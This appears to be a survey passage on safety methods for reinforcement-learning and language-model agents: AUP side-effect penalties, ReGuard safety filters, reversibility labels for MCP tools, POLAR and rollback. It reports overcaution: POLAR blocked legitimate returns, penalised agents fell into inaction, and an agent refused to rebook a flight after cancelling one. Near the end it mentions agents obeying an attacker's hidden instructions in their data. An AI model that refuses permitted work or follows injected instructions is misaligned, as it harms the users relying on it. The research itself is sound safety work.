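Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue auxiliary rewards. Its one substantial test outside small gridworlds has been in SafeLife, a set of games based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, and an agent moves around creating and destroying them. Small changes can spread widely. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the games, described AUP and relative reachability as not ready for environments this large and changeable.

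In the 2020 study, Turner and colleagues rewarded agents for creating grey cells or removing red ones. The agents could also see green cells, but the task reward did not depend on them. The researchers measured side effects by how much the green patterns differed from what they would have been without the agent.

The gridworld agents had learned from rewards that assign a separate random value to each state, but the games have billions of states, too many for this approach. The researchers instead had an agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained an encoder to compress each picture of the game into a single number. They used this number as the auxiliary reward, without choosing what it should represent. The agent spent a million steps learning to maximise it, then 3.9 million steps learning the actual task with an AUP penalty that compared each action with a single no-op.

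| Task | Side effects, compared with an agent without a penalty | Reward, compared with the same agent |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Create grey cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while other cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The researchers got their best result on the task they had used to tune their settings. They also tested the agents in the same environments used for training. In another experiment, they used a new environment in every episode, and side effects increased but stayed below those of the agent without a penalty.

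A simpler penalty, based on how many cells differed from the start, prevented more side effects than AUP on the second and third tasks but earned less reward. On the fourth task, where the world changed by itself, it usually earned no reward. The starting-state baseline had shown the same weakness in gridworlds.

One auxiliary reward worked well but four or eight worked worse, which was hard to explain because the agent had needed about five in the gridworlds. If the penalty's weight was too high, the agent stopped moving. The study did not show that AUP can work from images alone, because only the encoder used images and the rest of the learning used the game's internal description of the cells. Turner and colleagues noted that AUP had not yet been tested in partially observable environments, where some relevant facts are hidden from the agent.

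No later study appears to have extended AUP to camera images or robots. Turner included the SafeLife experiments in his 2022 thesis. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also used SafeLife, but trained a second agent on the environment's own measure of side effects, a measure that AUP does not need. Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reuses AUP's formula to supervise AI agents, with arbitrary scores in place of the auxiliary Q-values.

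### Labelled failures or none

Someone has to label failures for a latent safety filter. In the Skittles experiment, the researchers labeled them by hand, and the recordings included 150 spills. The filter can't account for a hazard that its world model can't predict, and the designer has to compute a new safety value for each new type of failure. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this recomputation by training one filter for many possible failure sets, so a user can specify what to avoid with a picture. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) aims for the same flexibility using language.

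Treating everything unfamiliar as a failure reduces the need for labels but does not eliminate it. In the block-pulling test, 28 per cent of runs failed with a filter that learned only from successful recordings, compared with 20 per cent with UNISafe, which also used labelled failures.

AUP needs no labels, so it might discourage damage that nobody thought to label. For example, a filter trained only on spilled sweets would not have learned to stop the arm from knocking over a cup beside the bag. An AUP penalty might discourage this if knocking over the cup changed how well the arm could pursue its auxiliary reward. But nobody could predict whether it would, because the encoder might barely represent the cup, and a large enough task reward could outweigh the penalty.

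With labelled spills, a designer can count how many the filter prevents and set its threshold accordingly. AUP doesn't define a spill or any other particular harm, so the designer has no comparable count. To evaluate it in SafeLife, Turner and colleagues had to decide that green cells mattered, even though the agent's reward didn't depend on them. AUP also shapes only the policy that the agent eventually learns, so the agent can still cause serious damage during training. A latent safety filter can train entirely on existing recordings, but somebody must first collect recordings that include failures.

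## Language-model agents and actions that cannot be undone

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools, such as a file editor, an online shop or an email account. Nobody can list all the states of a mailbox, a company database and the people who read them. The agent receives only the text its tools return, so if a colleague edits a file the agent has already read, the agent can't detect the change until it rereads the file. Many of its actions also have effects outside the computer. For example, deleting an email does not make a customer who has already read it forget it.

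Some researchers train a safety filter on text, much like the latent safety filters trained on images. Others ask people to declare, for each tool, which actions an agent can undo.

### A safe set learned from text

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) presents ReGuard, a safety filter for language-model agents. ReGuard's latent state z is a language model's internal representation of what the agent has recently read and done. The true state s also includes everything the agent has not read.

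Most guardrails for language models classify text by comparing it with examples that people have labelled as harmful. "Buy two more" would pass such a check, although it could empty the user's bank account. With ReGuard, the designer defines failure by outcomes instead. For a shopping assistant, the failure set might contain every bank balance below the user's monthly living costs. The margin is then the balance minus those costs.

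The same z can fit several true states, for instance when it is unclear whether a payment went through. A strict definition of the safe set would require that none of these states is a failure. Pandya and colleagues mention this definition but use a single estimate of the state for simplicity. Even an exact solution would therefore protect the user only to the extent that the estimate is correct.

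Pandya and colleagues learn the safe set from the discounted safety equation, with the margin measured after the action. A language model builds each action out of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it produces a number for each of 128,256 possible tokens, and normally a higher number makes a token more likely to come next. Pandya and colleagues train the model so that these numbers become safety values, with a negative number predicting failure. They treat each token as an action, but the world changes only when the reply ends, so they apply discounting only then. During training they consider only the most likely tokens, which together account for 90 per cent of the original model's probability. Without this limit, a model trained purely for safety could start producing gibberish.

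At run time, ReGuard works like other safety filters and replaces any proposed action whose value is not positive.

### Driving from a written description

The main test is a simulated car that moves at a constant 10 m/s. Every half second, the model receives a description of the car's position and heading, two obstacles and the edges of the track, and chooses to steer left, right or straight. The car has to reach the end of the track without hitting anything, which makes this a reach-avoid problem. Pandya and colleagues chose driving because they could train a nearly ideal filter on the true state for comparison. They do not suggest that language models should drive real cars.

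| Model in control | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter trained on the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, using text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Small model trained on another model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Working from text therefore lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. It also made training slower. ReGuard took 66 hours to train on one GPU, while the filter that used the true state took one hour on the same type of GPU.

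ReGuard accepted 99 per cent of safe actions, but it also accepted 44 per cent of unsafe ones, meaning actions after which the car would fail even if ReGuard took over immediately. It therefore overestimates its ability to recover.

Discounting does not explain this optimism. In a pure avoid problem, discounting can only raise the safety value, which is why a filter can accept the top of a long ramp. But the car also has to reach a target, so its equation combines the safety margin l and the value Q′ of the next action with a second margin g, which is negative until the car gets there:

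Q = (1 − γ) min{ g, l } + γ min{ l, max{ g, max Q′ } }.

The first minimum is never greater than the second, so giving it weight cannot raise the value, and any error in an exact solution would be on the cautious side. The recovery policy is a more likely cause. ReGuard's classification of which situations were recoverable matched the true-state filter's almost perfectly, but ReGuard drove worse and couldn't always carry out the recovery.

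The general-purpose models were poor judges of safety in other ways. GPT-5 rejected 92 per cent of unsafe actions but also 98 per cent of safe ones. Llama-3.1-70B accepted about 95 per cent of each kind. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5 had little chance to reason, so the comparison is weak evidence about how well newer models would do without a filter.

### Five clicks before checkout

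In a second test, the agent manages a cart of up to ten items in a simulated online shop. The user's budget is $50, and the agent can remove at most five items before checkout.

With this limit, an agent can make failure unavoidable well before checkout. Suppose the cart contains five items at $20 and five at $8, for a total of $140. If the agent removes the five $20 items, the rest cost $40. If its first click removes an $8 item instead, the best it can do with the remaining four clicks is remove four $20 items, which leaves $52. The cart therefore left the safe set at the first click, even though the agent could still remove four more items.

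Pandya and colleagues tried eight starting carts. ReGuard stayed within budget on seven, and the small model it was based on did so on five. With so few carts, a difference of two could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o also stayed within budget on seven, without any special training. Pandya and colleagues suggest that a model may already have learned good recovery policies for tasks that are common in public web text. If so, a trained filter would be more useful for unfamiliar tasks, such as steering a car from a list of distances.

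### Why stopping the agent is not enough

When a typical guardrail detects danger, it blocks the action and the agent does nothing. Doing nothing can be the worst choice, as on the brow of the ramp. Pandya and colleagues tested this by training a version of Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to predict whether the car's next move would cause a crash. They ended the run whenever it predicted one.

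This guard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the researchers could stop the simulation just before a crash, whereas a real car would keep moving. The guard did not raise the success rate, because a car stopped before a crash still has not reached its goal.

Adding a recovery policy hardly helped. One such policy reached the goal in 81.9 per cent of runs when it was in control throughout, but it was of little use when it took over after Llama Guard's warning, because the warning came too late. On a ramp three squares long, a guard of this kind would first warn on the bottom square, although the robot could no longer avoid failure once it was on the top one. In effect, such a guard has learned only the first round of elimination. ReGuard learns when to intervene together with what to do, so it can take over while there is still time to steer away. It had the highest success rate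 with all three agents it guarded, although the researchers had trained it with only one.

When an agent that works with files refuses an action, the user often loses only time. But if an agent cancels a customer's old flight and then refuses to book the new one, the customer is left without a flight. A guard that refused the cancellation would have left the customer better off, but it would have had to predict that the agent would later refuse the booking.

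Pandya and colleagues also tested ReGuard as an adviser to a driver played by another language model. Success rose from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent. It rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent with a second simulated driver, which ignored advice unless it sounded urgent and did the opposite of what the adviser recommended. However, the researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering direction, so it only had to learn how to phrase the advice. The results show that a filter can learn to influence another model through language, but not how people would respond. People could also learn to ignore a filter that has learned to sound urgent whenever this works.

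### The need for a simulator

ReGuard learns from the consequences of its actions, including failures, over 400,000 training iterations for driving and 80,000 for shopping. Pandya and colleagues list their reliance on an accurate simulator of those consequences as a limitation. A developer can copy a shop's website and let an agent overspend in the copy, but simulating how a customer will react to an email or what a company will do with leaked data is much harder.

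A language-model agent could in principle learn a world model from recordings, as the robots in the previous section did. It would have the same problem with events missing from the recordings, and those events would be more varied than spilled sweets or fallen blocks. Pandya and colleagues give no formal guarantee of safety, and each filter works only for the failure set it was trained on.

### Penalties for language-model agents

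Attainable utility preservation (AUP) needs no failure set, but someone still has to supply the auxiliary Q-functions. In Overman and Bayati's version, someone instead has to supply other models that score each action against a cautious default, such as deferring to a person.

A penalty can also stop an agent from completing its task. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language-model agents with penalties for breaking rules, such as running a destructive command or acting before completing a required check. When they removed the reward for finishing the task and trained on the penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every run. They call this the "inaction trap".

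Part of the cause is how the training works. The agent tries the same task several times, and the algorithm makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely. If four attempts all fail and only success is rewarded, they all score 0 and the agent learns nothing. If two of them also broke a rule that carries a penalty of 1, the scores are 0, 0, −1 and −1, and the average is −0.5. The algorithm then reinforces the two attempts that broke no rule. This is useful if the agent was trying to do the task properly in those attempts, but an attempt in which it did nothing would also score 0 and be reinforced equally.

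Li and Shi solved this by keeping the reward for success and adding a smaller reward for required steps, such as completing the check. They also showed the agent a few examples of following the rules, and reduced the extra rewards and penalties once it followed them reliably. On simulated administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained this way did the tasks without breaking rules in nearly all their attempts, while agents trained with only the success reward broke rules in nearly every attempt.

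They also tested an agent on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that require real computer commands. The agent averaged 0.66 harmful actions per attempt with the penalty and 3.71 without it. It also took about three times as many productive actions with the penalty, so it had not just become passive. But it completed few of the tasks either way, about 10 per cent with the penalty and 12 per cent without it, so the test cannot show how much the penalty would lower the completion rate of an agent that is good at these tasks.

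These penalties apply to listed violations, so they are more like a failure set for actions than a general measure of impact. But impact measures can also lead agents to do nothing, as happened with the SafeLife agents that stopped moving.

### Declaring what an agent can undo

A designer without a simulator can write down in advance which actions are reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) does this for 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to software.

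| Class | What it means | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the previous state exactly | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | 115 |

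An action belongs in R1 only if someone has recorded the complete previous state, the agent has the authority to restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Sending content to outsiders is always R4, even if the agent can delete the message later.

More than half of the tools that change anything are in R4. This count doesn't account for how often agents use each tool, so the share of an agent's actions that are irreversible may differ. The class can also depend on the details of a call. For example, a call that only previews a file edit changes nothing. If the software doesn't recognise a call, it assigns R4. By default, it prompts a person before any action in R2, R3 or R4.

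MCP already lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but none of its marks can express that an action is compensable. Waghmare and Sufi converted the marks on 481 tools into their own classes, and for 118 tools the result differed from the class they had assigned themselves. For 61 tools, only one of the two systems would require the agent to ask for permission.

### What recovery depends on

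Waghmare and Sufi also took actions on test files, databases and web pages, then tried to undo them. Some tests used Git, which records successive versions of files in "commits".

| Action | Attempt to undo it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edits a file, then a colleague edits another paragraph | Restore the saved copy | The colleague's work disappears too |
| The same | Merge the versions, removing only the agent's edit | The colleague's work survives |
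| The agent makes a Git commit during an unfinished merge | Use the documented undo command | The files return, but Git loses its record of the merge |
| The agent makes a Git commit, then a colleague makes another | Undo the latest commit | The colleague's commit leaves the history and the agent's stays |
| The agent creates a database table, then someone adds a row | Delete the table | The database looks as it did before, but the new row is gone |
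| The agent closes a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box | Reopen the tab | The text returns in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari |

If the agent and the colleague had edited the same line, the merging procedure left the file unchanged so a person could decide. Unsaved text in a web page's rich-text editor did not return in any of the three browsers. The outcome depended on what the software had saved, what others had done since, and which recovery method the researchers used.

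The colleague's edit raises the same problem as the owner's sandwich. Restoring the saved copy uses the starting-state baseline, while merging the two edits approximates the inaction baseline if they do not overlap.

These tests were small, and the researchers chose them to check particular claims. They show that some labels need extra conditions, but not how often recovery works in practice. For example, the registry had classed Git commits as restorable, but in the merge test the documented undo command did not restore everything.

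### How reliable the labels are

The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with help from AI, and only Sufi reviewed them. He assessed 150 tools and rated 148, leaving two undecided for lack of evidence. For 139 of the ratings, he approved an AI system's suggestions in batches. His ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six.

Waghmare and Sufi warn that this is neither an independent check nor an estimate of accuracy. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry classed as restorable, but the review put only two tools in that class and raised the number of irreversible tools from 34 to 65. The reviewer and the registry sometimes made different assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change and who could carry out the recovery. Both depend on the particular workplace, so they can't be determined from a label attached to the tool alone.

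The AI suggestions also contained errors. In one case, the AI rated a browser search tool as having no effect because it missed an option that writes the results to a file. A designer who relied on that rating would let the agent write files without asking.

### A graded score

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) quantifies such declarations. For each tool in a customer-service system, a person writes down how an agent could reverse the tool's effect and gives a weight w between 0 and 1 for confidence in that entry.

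| Declared relation | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses the effect exactly | w |
| The effect is reversible under a stated condition | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for the effect, with some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| The effect is irreversible | 0 |
| The effect reaches outside the system | 0 |

Before the agent acts, POLAR looks for a sequence of tools that would undo the proposed action. The sequence's score is the score of its weakest step. POLAR blocks the action if it finds no sequence or if the score is below 0.80. For example, if cancelling a booking has a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.81 and the agent may make the booking. If the loss is 0.15, the score is 0.765 and POLAR blocks the booking.

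Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. POLAR raised the average task reward in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two stronger ones lost reward. Five of the six models did worse on the retail tasks. GPT-OSS-120B lost the most, with its reward falling from 0.455 to 0.213.

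In retail, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods. A customer may well have wanted the return, and blocking it because the agent cannot reverse it prevents the agent from doing its job.

It is also unclear whether the improvement on the airline tasks came from judging reversibility. In a separate test with one of the weaker models, Kang and colleagues let POLAR accept only exact reversals. Since the airline system had none, POLAR blocked almost every change. The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. For a weak agent that makes many mistakes, blocking nearly everything may work as well as judging reversibility. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not show a benefit beyond cautious refusal.

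POLAR also never carries out the undo sequence, even in a simulation, so the score depends on a person's belief that the sequence would work. Waghmare and Sufi's tests show how such beliefs can be wrong. Task reward doesn't measure prevented harm, and nobody labelled the blocked actions as harmful or harmless.

### When the user changes their mind

Reversibility also affects how easily an agent can respond to new instructions. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) consider a user who changes a request while the agent is working on it. They divide the agent's actions into four classes. Reading a file is "idempotent", by which they mean that it leaves the world unchanged. Creating a file is reversible because the agent can delete it. Booking a ticket is compensable if the agent can cancel for a fee. Settling a payment is irreversible.

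They distinguish the agent's own information from the state of the world. The agent can always discard part of its recent text and continue from an earlier point, but this does not bring back an email it has sent. From these definitions they conclude that the reversibility of an agent's actions limits its flexibility. If new instructions conflict with an irreversible action the agent has already taken, no planning method can satisfy them completely.

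Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio, the share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible. They claim that if this ratio is ρ, an agent that takes n actions should expect at least (1 − ρ)n actions with unavoidable costs. This does not follow, because the ratio does not depend on how often the agent uses each tool. An agent with one tool for reading files and another for sending emails has a ratio of 0.5. If it reads 99 files and sends one email, the formula gives at least 50 such actions, but the agent has taken only one.

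Their practical method is sounder. When the user revises the request, the agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with it. It keeps everything before that action, undoes or compensates for what followed as far as it can, and makes a new plan. In tests with DeepSeek-V3, this method wasted 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again, and the results were of similar quality (3.07 and 3.17 on a five-point scale). The tools were simulated and came with correct labels, so the tests did not include the hard part of finding out whether a real action is reversible.

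### Few systems can roll back

Even a correct label is useful only if the system can carry out the recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next, and found 269 that deal with retrieving stored information but only 27 that offer any form of rollback.

The 27 works cover three abilities: restoring an agent's own stored information, compensating for a partly finished task, and reversing an effect on the outside world. Ding and colleagues find that the last is the rarest, though it matters most when an agent has made a payment or deleted someone's data. They counted published research, so their results do not show how many commercial products have these abilities.

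The tests developers use give them little reason to add rollback. Ding and colleagues point out that AppWorld and τ-bench, two common tests for agents, check whether an action was correct but not whether anyone could trace and reverse a wrong one. To make its actions traceable and reversible, an agent has to record, when it acts, what it changed and which stored information led to the change. If an agent makes payments based on a false note in its memory, correcting the note later does not show which payments those were.

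### What the labels inherit from each notion

Reversibility labels are closest to the unreachability penalty, with the state just before the action as the baseline. An action in R0 or R1 would have a penalty of 0 and one in R4 a penalty of 1. Compensation resembles the partial credit that Krakovna and colleagues give for reaching a similar state. Waghmare and Sufi cite relative reachability as a precedent. Unlike the original measures, their classes account for who has the authority to restore the old state and whether other people have already seen the new one.

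Like impact measures, the labels fail to distinguish harmful changes from wanted ones, since a refund and a theft can both be irreversible.

These systems borrow from control theory the practice of checking each action in advance and assuming the worst about unknown ones. Kang and colleagues compare their search to reachability analysis, and POLAR's weakest-step rule resembles the minimum in the safety value function. But POLAR takes the minimum over the steps of an undo sequence rather than over the agent's future margins. It has no failure set, and its score does not show whether the agent can stay out of one.

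In the shopping cart example, removing an $8 item is restorable if the shop lets the agent put it back. But after that first click, the agent can no longer get the cart within budget, because putting the item back does not restore the click it used. Actions that have no effect can also lead to failure. If a server's disk is filling up and the agent spends the last few minutes reading log files, every call is in R0, but the server still crashes.

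Sometimes the irreversible action is the safe one. When an agent reports a stolen card to the bank, it discloses information that it can't take back, so the action belongs in R4. But reporting the theft may be the only way to keep the account from being emptied, and an agent that has to wait for permission may act too late.

Waghmare and Sufi's software takes some account of an agent's earlier actions. Once an agent has read data in a session, any call that could send data out moves to R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied this rule to recordings of an agent that had sometimes followed an attacker's instructions hidden in its data. The rule would have required permission before the harmful action in all 29 cases they could trace, while a simpler rule requiring permission before every write would have caught 18. The other 11 would have been caught only because the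 rule treats fetching a web page as a possible way to leak data. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the rule would have interrupted the agent 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler one. The rule covers one kind of dangerous sequence that somebody thought of beforehand, whereas a safety value function covers every sequence that leads to the failure set.

A designer could combine the two approaches by adding "an R4 action without permission" to the failure set of a filter like ReGuard. The filter could then learn to avoid situations in which every remaining option is irreversible, as when an agent waits to cancel a booking until the free cancellation period has ended. It would still need accurate labels and a simulator to learn from.
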